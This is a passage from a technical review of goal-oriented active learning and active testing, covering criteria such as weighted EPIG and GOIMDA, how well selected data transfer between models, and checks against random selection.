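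The number of groups can be very large. With 1,000 hypotheses, there are 166 million possible groups of three. The developer also has to classify each action as acceptable or unacceptable, which discards the size of the losses. In the flood example, building the wall too high is a far less costly mistake than building it too low, but both would count as wrong unless she set a tolerance.

Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making*, ask which records a doctor should obtain before choosing a treatment for a particular patient. Each record shows what happened to an earlier patient under one treatment, and access may require a lengthy legal process. Their criterion is the expected information gain about which treatment is best for the new patient. For each available record, the computer does the following:

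1. Draw a possible outcome from the current model and refit the model as if the record contained it.
2. Sample the new patient's expected outcome under every treatment, many times over.
3. Count how often each treatment comes out best, and calculate the entropy of these frequencies.
4. Repeat with other possible outcomes and average the entropies.

The doctor then requests the record with the lowest average. This avoids spending effort on a treatment that is almost certainly not the best, even if its exact effect is uncertain. Filstroff and colleagues report more accurate decisions than with existing criteria on simulated and real data. But 1,000 records with 20 imagined outcomes each require refitting the model 20,000 times, so the researchers suggest running the refits in parallel or narrowing the set of records first.

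The method extends to a group of patients, with one approximation. For 100 patients and three treatments, there are more than $10^{47}$ possible combinations of best treatments, so the researchers add up the patients' separate entropies instead of computing the joint entropy. The sum is an upper bound on the joint entropy, and the two are close when knowing the best treatment for one patient reveals little about the best treatment for another.

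Entropy also ignores how much would be lost by choosing the wrong treatment, which was one of Lindner and colleagues' reasons for not using information about the optimal policy. The recipe would instead use the expected loss of the chosen treatments, which can be estimated from the samples already drawn in the second step. For each refitted model, the computer would average the sampled outcomes for every treatment and keep the best average. This requires no more refits than computing the entropy.

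### Training a network to choose

A developer who will face the same kind of problem many times can do most of the computation in advance. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (Huang, Guo, Acerbi and Kaski, 2024) describes a network trained on simulated problems to approximate the search for the best action. The minimisation then doesn't have to be run during the experiment, but the result depends on how good the approximation is.

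*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains one network both to choose queries and to draw conclusions from the results. The network receives the data collected so far and a description of the target, which can be some of the model's parameters or its predictions on a target distribution. It then proposes the next query and estimates the target. The training experiments are simulated, so the true value is known, and the network earns a reward when its estimate gives that value a higher probability. As in deep adaptive design, training covers whole sequences of queries, so the network can learn to plan ahead.

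The user can switch between targets without retraining, as long as the training included them. This is useful when the model has nuisance parameters, which affect the data but are not of interest. ALINE's reward is always the log-probability of the target, so the user can choose what to gain information about but can't specify an arbitrary loss.

The average total reward is a lower bound on the information gained, and the gap between them is the average KL divergence between the exact posterior and the network's estimate. Training can therefore favour less informative data if the network estimates the posterior more accurately from them. The network also estimates each parameter separately, so its estimate omits any relationships between parameters that might matter for the decision.

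### Following the gradient of the goal

GOIMDA, the method introduced in *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2026), avoids both retraining and an explicit posterior. It works with any goal $\mathcal{G}$ that is a smooth function of the model's parameters, such as the loss on target inputs or the performance of the design the model recommends.

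The method uses influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how one example affects a fitted model. Let $H$ be the curvature matrix of the training loss. Adding an example with a small weight $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(x,y)$, where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the example's loss. If the goal is a loss to be minimised, the resulting improvement is about $\epsilon$ times

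$$\nabla\mathcal{G}^\top H^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla\ell(x,y)\big].$$

The learner calculates this score as follows:

1. Fit the main model, and fit an ensemble of separate networks on different subsets of the data.
2. Use the ensemble to predict the unknown labels of the candidates and the target inputs.
3. Calculate the gradient of the goal and multiply it by $H^{-1}$, using an iterative method that never constructs the matrix.
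4. Combine the result with each candidate's expected gradient, and query the candidate with the highest score.

For example, suppose a model predicts the average of its labels for every input, and its ten labels average 2. The loss is half the squared error. If the ensemble predicts 3 for the target and 4 for a candidate, the score is $(2-3)(2-4)=2$. Dividing by the ten labels gives a predicted improvement of 0.2. If the candidate's label is 4, adding it would move the prediction to 2.18 and reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.335, a true improvement of 0.165.

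This linear approximation omits most of what makes information valuable. Suppose the ensemble assigns equal probability to labels of 0 and 4 for another candidate. The two gradients cancel, so the score is zero. But an observation can be useful even if it doesn't change a prediction on average. Averaged over the results a doctor expects, a test leaves the probability of an illness unchanged, yet it can still lead to better treatment. GOIMDA gives a candidate a high score only if, averaged over the ensemble's predicted labels, the main model is wrong in a particular direction. If the main model and the ensemble always agreed, every score would be zero.

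The paper presents this dependence on the model's bias as a strength. In a simulation with logistic regression, using the true bias required the fewest labels, and estimating it by resampling required nearly as few. Ignoring the bias was less efficient, though still better than random selection.

Yao and colleagues also compared GOIMDA with BALD and random selection on handwritten digits. The table gives the median number of labels needed to reach each accuracy, over four runs.

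| Accuracy | GOIMDA | BALD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 108 | 109 | 150 |
| 90% | 422 | 445 | 901 |
| 95% | 1,150 | 1,589 | 4,522 |

GOIMDA also did best on handwritten letters, but it was about level with BALD on movie reviews. The comparison with random selection is fair because both used the same network. The comparison with BALD is less clear because BALD's network had extra layers that switch off random parts to estimate uncertainty. The paper doesn't compare GOIMDA with EPIG, so the results don't show whether it is better than other criteria aimed at prediction. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on accurate predictions for unseen data, and that choosing batches by individual score could produce redundant labels.

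### Losses with a closed-form minimum

In *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, Huang and colleagues keep the recipe intact and restrict the loss, so that a formula replaces the search for the best action. The formula applies to losses based on a Bregman divergence. For a convex function $\phi$ of one variable, this is

$$D_\phi(x,a)=\phi(x)-\phi(a)-\phi'(a)(x-a),$$

the height of the curve at $x$ above its tangent at $a$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $a=x$. With $\phi(x)=x^2$ it is the squared error $(x-a)^2$. A version for lists of probabilities gives log loss.

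Suppose the loss is $D_\phi(z,a)$ and the mean of $z$ under current beliefs is $\mu$. Taking the average, then adding and subtracting $\phi(\mu)$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[D_\phi(z,a)]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]-\phi(\mu)\big)+D_\phi(\mu,a).$$

Only the last term depends on the action, and it is zero when $a=\mu$. The best action is therefore the mean, whatever $\phi$ is, and the generalised entropy is $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]-\phi(\mu)$. For squared error, this is the variance. The learner still has to average over possible labels and target inputs, but it no longer has to search for the best action for each one.

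The full framework allows any loss of the form

$$\ell(z,a)=w(z)\,D_\phi\big(T(z),a\big),$$

where $T$ transforms the outcome, for example by turning a class label into a list of zeros and a one, and $w$ sets how much each outcome matters. The weights don't spoil the formula. Let $\bar w$ be the average weight under the beliefs $p$, and define reweighted beliefs $p_w(z)=w(z)p(z)/\bar w$. The expected loss is then $\bar w$ times the unweighted expected loss under $p_w$, so the best action is the mean of $T(z)$ under $p_w$.

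This family includes every smooth loss that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score. It excludes losses for which the best action is not a mean of this kind, such as absolute error, where the best guess is the median. The cost of the flood wall doesn't fit either, but the town can compare all three walls directly. The formula helps most when there are too many actions to compare.

A criterion derived from the downstream loss gives the expected loss under the model, which may differ from the actual loss. If the model's mean is $\mu$ and the true mean is $\mu^\star$, acting on the model adds $D_\phi(\mu^\star,\mu)$ to the lowest achievable loss. A learner with the wrong model can therefore match its criterion to the loss and still choose poor data.

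### Weighted criteria

Applying the formula to weighted log loss gives weighted EPIG. With the earlier notation, where $y_*$ is the unknown label of a target input $x_*$, it is

$$\mathrm{EPIG}_w(x)=\mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)\,p(y\mid x)}\Big[\bar w(x_*)\,H[p_w(y_*\mid x_*)]-\bar w(x_*,x,y)\,H[p_w(y_*\mid x_*,x,y)]\Big].$$

Weighted expected variance reduction has the same form, with the variance in place of the entropy. If every weight is 1, both reduce to the unweighted criteria.

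Suppose a scan shows either a serious illness, with weight 50, or a minor one, with weight 1. The table gives the uncertainty that weighted EPIG is designed to reduce.

| Probability of serious illness | Entropy (bits) | Weighted uncertainty | Best report under the weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 3.64 | 0.847 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 3.55 | 0.980 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 1.03 | 0.998 |

Unweighted entropy is highest for the scan with even odds and equal for the other two. With the weights, entropy is slightly higher for a patient with a 10% chance of serious illness than for one with an even chance, and more than three times as high as for one with a 90% chance. A drawback of the weighted loss, shown in the last column, is that the best report for a 10% risk is 85%, so these reports cannot be read as ordinary probabilities.

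A developer might instead put the weights into the loss used to train the model, and then choose data with ordinary EPIG. Huang and colleagues show that this is not equivalent to weighting the criterion. The weighted criterion changes how much each target outcome matters, but weighted training also changes the model's predictions about candidate labels. With the weights above, an ideally trained model would assign an 85% probability of serious illness to a scan whose true probability is 10%. The learner would then choose data as if such scans would be labelled serious 85% of the time, rather than 10%. To correct this, the developer would have to add another set of weights to the criterion.

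Another incorrect shortcut is to reweight the predicted classes for each target input but leave the target distribution unchanged. Inputs that are likely to have important labels should also count for more overall. A scan with a 10% chance of serious illness has an average weight of 5.9, while one with a 0.1% chance has an average weight of 1.05.

Weighted EPIG requires computation of the same order as ordinary EPIG. Weighted variance reduction generally requires extra sampling, but it simplifies for a Gaussian process with weights $w(z)=e^{\alpha z}$. If the prediction at a target input has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the fall in variance there is multiplied by the average weight, $\exp(\alpha m+\alpha^2v/2)$. With $\alpha=1$, a given fall in variance counts about 148 times as much at a target with a predicted mean of 5 as at an equally uncertain target with a predicted mean of 0.

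### What happens when the criterion targets another loss

Huang and colleagues used these exponential weights in a test with one-dimensional inputs between −8 and 8. The learner started with three labels and requested 25 more. The table gives the average test errors over 25 runs.

| Selection | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.924 | 343.4 |
| Expected variance reduction | 0.345 | 107.1 |
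| Weighted expected variance reduction | 1.587 | 72.06 |

Each criterion did best on the loss it was derived from. On plain squared error, the weighted criterion did much worse than random selection, by over four times the standard error of the difference. It favoured regions where the function was high, which left too few labels for the rest. The reverse mismatch was less harmful, since the unweighted criterion still beat random selection on the weighted loss.

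The weights in this test are extreme. The true function has a narrow peak about 17 high, where the weight is tens of millions of times as large as where the function is zero. Roughly nine tenths of the total weight falls on one of the 97 test inputs, at the top of that peak. A weighted error of 72 corresponds to a typical error of about 8.5, so even the best method missed the peak by about half its height. The model probably contributed to this error, because it assumes the function varies over distances of about 1 unit, and the peak is only about a quarter as wide. The test clearly shows that mismatch can do harm, but milder weights would probably produce smaller differences.

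The same pattern held on three real datasets (concrete, yachts and house prices), where the weights $e^{-z}$ favoured accuracy for low values. The researchers left the outputs in their original units, so a value 10 units lower counts about 22,000 times as much.

The classification tests used more moderate weights. On datasets of vehicle outlines, satellite images and spoken vowels, two classes had a weight of 50 and the rest a weight of 1. The learner started with five labels per class and acquired 100 more. Weighted EPIG acquired more labels from the two important classes than ordinary EPIG or random selection, and it lowered the weighted test loss. The researchers didn't report accuracy because it corresponds to a different loss, which neither criterion was designed to reduce.

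They also tested the Linex loss, which penalises large overestimates much more than underestimates:

$$\ell(z,a)=e^{\alpha(a-z)}-\alpha(a-z)-1,\qquad \alpha>0.$$

On the house prices, the criterion derived from Linex gave the lowest Linex loss and expected variance reduction gave the lowest squared error, often with a tenfold difference between them. This is hard to explain, because the model was a Gaussian process, which gives Gaussian beliefs about $z$. If those beliefs have variance $v$, the best guess under Linex lies $\alpha v/2$ below the mean, and its expected loss is $\alpha^2v/2$. The Linex criterion is therefore a constant times expected variance reduction, and both should choose the same inputs. The difference may come from sampling error in the scores or from how the final predictions were made, so it is weak evidence that the two losses require different data.

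## When the goal is uncertain: broad criteria, random samples and checks

A criterion derived from one loss can do worse than random selection when measured by another, as Huang and colleagues found with their weighted criterion. Matching a criterion closely to one goal is therefore risky if the developer may have chosen the wrong goal or may later use the data for something else.

The loss a researcher chooses may itself be a stand-in for her goal. Chemists train models called interatomic potentials to predict energies and forces in molecules, and may judge them by the mean absolute error or by the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors. Suppose nine of ten errors are 1 and the other is 10. Reducing the largest to 5 lowers the root mean squared error by 44% but the mean absolute error by only 26%. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active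 Learning of MLIPs* (2026) compared active and random selection of training data for such models and found that active selection gave larger gains in root mean squared error than in mean absolute error. If the chemists care about the typical error, the root mean squared error would make active selection look more useful than it is.

The intended use of a dataset can also change after collection. DeltaQwen's comparisons produced the best policy but the worst reward model, so a developer who collected them for DPO might regret it if she later needed a reward model.

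### Data that outlive the model

Labelled data often stay in use longer than the model that selected them. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested training one model on data selected by another. For text classification, they used a support vector machine using word counts and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. They tried every pairing of these models on four datasets, with up to three selection methods: uncertainty sampling, disagreement in a committee of models, and a version of BALD. Each run began with a random 2.5% of the pool labelled. They compared accuracy at 10% and 20% of the pool with accuracy from the same number of randomly selected examples, averaged over ten runs.

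Active selection beat random selection in 60.9% of comparisons (39 of 64) when the same model chose and was trained on the data, but in only 37.5% (48 of 128) when the models differed. Most differences were small, with a few exceptions. On product reviews, the CNN reached 74.1% accuracy with random data and 65.2% with data chosen by a committee of LSTMs. Always guessing the more common class would have scored about 64%.

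These percentages are a rough guide, because many of the comparisons share the same random baseline. Results were better on another task, finding names of people, places and organisations in text, where active selection helped almost every time, even when a different model had chosen the data.

Results with pretrained language models are more favourable. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on four datasets. They used three selection methods, collected 1,500 labels in steps of 50, and measured average performance over the whole run. The table shows the number of configurations in which active selection was significantly better or worse than random selection.

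| Model that chose the data | Part of the run | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the final model | All | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Same as the final model | After the first 500 labels | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| Different | All | 40 | 15 | 17 |
| Different | After the first 500 labels | 56 | 11 | 5 |

The results depended on the selection method. Over the whole run, data selected using one model's predictive entropy helped a different model in 10 of 24 configurations and harmed it in 11. Data from BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and varied, helped in 20 and harmed in 2. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that selecting by entropy yields many similar points from one part of the class boundary at a time, and that different models start in different parts.

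Their three models are fairly alike, so the results may not extend to a very different model. *ActiveLLM* (2024), reviewing other work on pretrained language models, notes that active learning tends to help less when the model that selects the data differs from the model trained on it. In chemistry, *Transferability of datasets between Machine-Learning Interaction Potentials* (2024) found that data actively selected with one algorithm typically didn't benefit another, but that examples people had designed to correct a model's systematic faults did transfer well.

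In *σTransfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) consider an easier case, in which a small network chooses data for a wider one of the same design. If the two networks' scores differ by at most $\delta$ for every candidate, the large network scores the small network's choice at most $2\delta$ below its own top-scoring candidate, because the small network can overrate the first by at most $\delta$ and underrate the second by at most $\delta$. The paper rescales the prior so that, under certain conditions, the scores converge as the networks get wider. This reduces the computation needed to follow the large network's criterion, but that criterion may still be wrong for the goal.

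### Broad criteria also favour some goals

A developer who doesn't know her goal might use BALD, which rewards information about the whole model, or select data at random. Both methods still favour some goals over others.

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the average recovery time in one of two patient groups, but doesn't yet know which. It can buy 12 labels, each the recovery time of one patient. The two averages are independent with variance 1, and each label adds noise of variance 1, so $n$ labels from a group reduce the variance of its average to $1/(1+n)$. BALD would divide the labels equally between the groups. But if the hospital's model splits group 2 into ten subgroups with separate, independent averages, BALD measures all 11 unknowns once before measuring any twice. At least ten of the 12 labels then go to group 2, only because the model describes that group in more detail.

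Random selection depends on the pool, though not on the model. If 90% of the available records come from group 1, about 90% of the labels will too.

The hospital could instead list the goals it thinks plausible, give each a probability $\pi_j$, and average their criteria:

$$S(x)=\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{VoI}_j(x).$$

With equal probabilities and squared error, a learner that uses this score alternates between the groups.

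| Selection | Labels from groups 1 and 2 | Variance if the goal is group 1 | Variance if the goal is group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion for group 1 | 12 and 0 | 0.077 | 1.000 |
| Criterion for group 2 | 0 and 12 | 1.000 | 0.077 |
| Averaged criterion | 6 and 6 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Random, 90% of pool from group 1 | 10.8 and 1.2 on average | 0.085 | 0.574 |

The averaged criterion is the second best of the three for each goal and has by far the lowest worst-case variance, but its variance is nearly twice that of the specialised criterion that matches the goal. If the hospital is 90% sure that it will need group 1, the averaged criterion selects nine labels from that group and three from the other, giving variances of 0.100 and 0.250 respectively.

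EPIG is already an average over target inputs, so the developer can average over plausible target distributions by sampling those inputs from a mixture of them. Averaging over losses takes more care, since the losses need a common scale. If the hospital measured squared error in days for group 1 and in hundredths of a day for group 2, group 2's error would count 10,000 times as much and all 12 labels would go to group 2.

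The formula also assumes that the hospital will know its goal by the time it acts, and so can choose the best action for that goal. If one action has to serve every goal, the developer should average the losses first and derive a single criterion from the averaged loss. In either case, the average covers only the goals that someone included.

Sometimes the choice of criterion matters little. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) selected one set of photographs to label for three tasks: classifying them, locating objects and outlining objects. With a pretrained network, classification accuracy was 0.505 for random selection and 0.511 for uncertainty sampling, and all the standard methods were about as close on the other two tasks. These gaps are within the reported variation over three runs. The paper's own method, which accounts for conflicts between the tasks, still ranked first,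 but its lead was smaller than without pretraining.

### Checking the criterion against the goal

Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, ask whether a team could leave active learning permanently switched on, confident that it would never do worse than random selection. Lowell and colleagues' results suggest not. For 75% of their combinations of model, dataset and number of labels, at least one selection method beat random selection, but a team has to choose its method before it sees the results. It can check its choice as it goes:

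1. Before selection begins, draw a test set at random from the target distribution and label it. Keep it away from the criterion, the training data and the tuning of settings.
2. Run a second learner that selects at random, with the same starting labels, model and budget.
3. After every round, plot the scores of the selected candidates next to the test loss of both learners.
4. Spend a fixed share of the main learner's queries, such as one in five, on random candidates.
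5. Decide in advance what result would make the team abandon the criterion.

The test set can need more labels than the training set. A random test set of $n$ labels measures an accuracy of $p$ with a 95% margin of error of about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy near 0.9, a margin of 0.03 takes roughly 400 labels, and halving the margin takes four times as many. The margin for the difference between two learners depends on how often only one of them is right. If this happens on 10% of the inputs, 400 labels measure the difference to within about 3 points, so the team can't reliably detect a loss of 1 or 2 points.

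The random learner is necessary because rising test performance doesn't show that selection helped. In one of Oh and colleagues' comparisons, active selection clearly improved on the starting model, but random selection improved on it more. Lowell and colleagues object that collecting a large random sample defeats the purpose of active learning. A small pilot needs fewer labels, but Lowell and colleagues also found that a method's early lead doesn't always last. The team can still add the random labels to the final training set or use them for a later model.

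The plot in step 3 is most informative if the criterion predicts the goal directly. If a learner using EPIG acquires one label at a time, the team can add up the scores and compare the total with the measured fall in test log loss. If the model keeps predicting improvements that don't occur, the team should suspect the model or the target distribution. BALD allows only a looser comparison. In the earlier Gaussian process example, its scores would have shown steady information gains while the predictions hardly improved.

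The random queries in step 4 can also serve as a test. The learner predicts each label before training on it and records whether the prediction was right. With a budget of 1,000 labels, this gives 200 test results, enough for a margin of error of about 0.04 at 90% accuracy. These results measure the average accuracy over the run rather than the accuracy of the final model. The random queries also reach groups that the criterion would never select, as in Dasgupta's example.

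For the last step, a team might switch to random selection if the active learner trails the random one by more than the margin of error. If it checks often, it needs a stricter rule. Suppose the two methods are equally good and each check has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that the active learner is worse. Ten independent checks would have a 22% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Requiring two bad results in a row would reduce this to about 0.5%. In practice, the checks share a test set, so their errors are correlated and the difference between the rules is smaller. The team should also keep some test labels out of these decisions, because the best of many test scores tends to be too high.

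### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, reduce the cost of a test set by choosing which test inputs to label:

1. Train a surrogate, a second model that predicts the labels of the test inputs.
2. Use it to estimate the loss of the model under test on each input.
3. Draw an input at random, favouring those with a high estimated loss, but giving every input some chance.
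4. Buy its label, and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Average the losses with Farquhar and colleagues' weights, which correct for the unequal chances.

Suppose a classifier with 90% accuracy is wrong on 46% of the inputs in an uncertain fifth of the pool and on 1% of the rest. Suppose also that the surrogate predicts these rates correctly but can't identify which predictions are wrong. The most precise way to estimate the classifier's accuracy is to sample each input in proportion to the square root of its chance of error, which puts 63% of the labels in the uncertain fifth. About 160 labels chosen this way give as precise an estimate as 400 chosen at random.

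Kossen and colleagues' rule samples in proportion to the expected loss itself. In this example, it would put 92% of the labels in the uncertain fifth and do no better than random testing, because each rare mistake elsewhere would get a weight of 10. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the square root of the expected squared loss, which gives the better rule here.

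In Kossen and colleagues' experiments with larger image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100. It did worse than random testing when they trained a network on only 250 images and used its own uncertainty in place of a surrogate. An overconfident model gives its worst mistakes a low estimated loss, so the method rarely samples them. A random forest, which makes different mistakes, worked much better as the surrogate. BALD worked poorly for choosing test points because it avoids noisy labels, and noise is part of the loss the test measures.

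Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used language models as surrogates and typically reduced estimation error by 25% to 50%. A model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one with 70 billion. But when the 70-billion-parameter model served as its own surrogate on a set of film reviews, active testing did badly. Of the 136 examples on which that model had the highest losses, 67% were mislabelled. The problem disappeared after the researchers removed these examples.

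Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that random testing beat standard active testing on two image datasets, probably because the surrogate estimated the losses poorly. Their remedy uses a separate, cheap predictor to label the whole test pool. If $\ell_i$ is the true loss on input $i$, $\tilde\ell_i$ is the loss against the cheap label and $\tilde R$ is the average of $\tilde\ell_i$ over the pool, they estimate the average of

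$$\ell_i-\lambda(\tilde\ell_i-\tilde R).$$

The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so for a fixed $\lambda$ it adds no bias, and it cancels some of the variation between inputs. If the estimate and its correction have correlation $\rho$, the best $\lambda$ multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, which is 0.36 when $\rho = 0.8$. Over 1,000 trials with up to 500 labels, the method had lower error than random testing on both image datasets, except that one setting of $\lambda$ only matched random testing on one dataset.

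Active testing is better suited to a final evaluation than to the round-by-round plots. It chooses inputs to label where one particular model is likely to be wrong, and those labels may give an imprecise estimate of a later model's performance if that model makes different mistakes.
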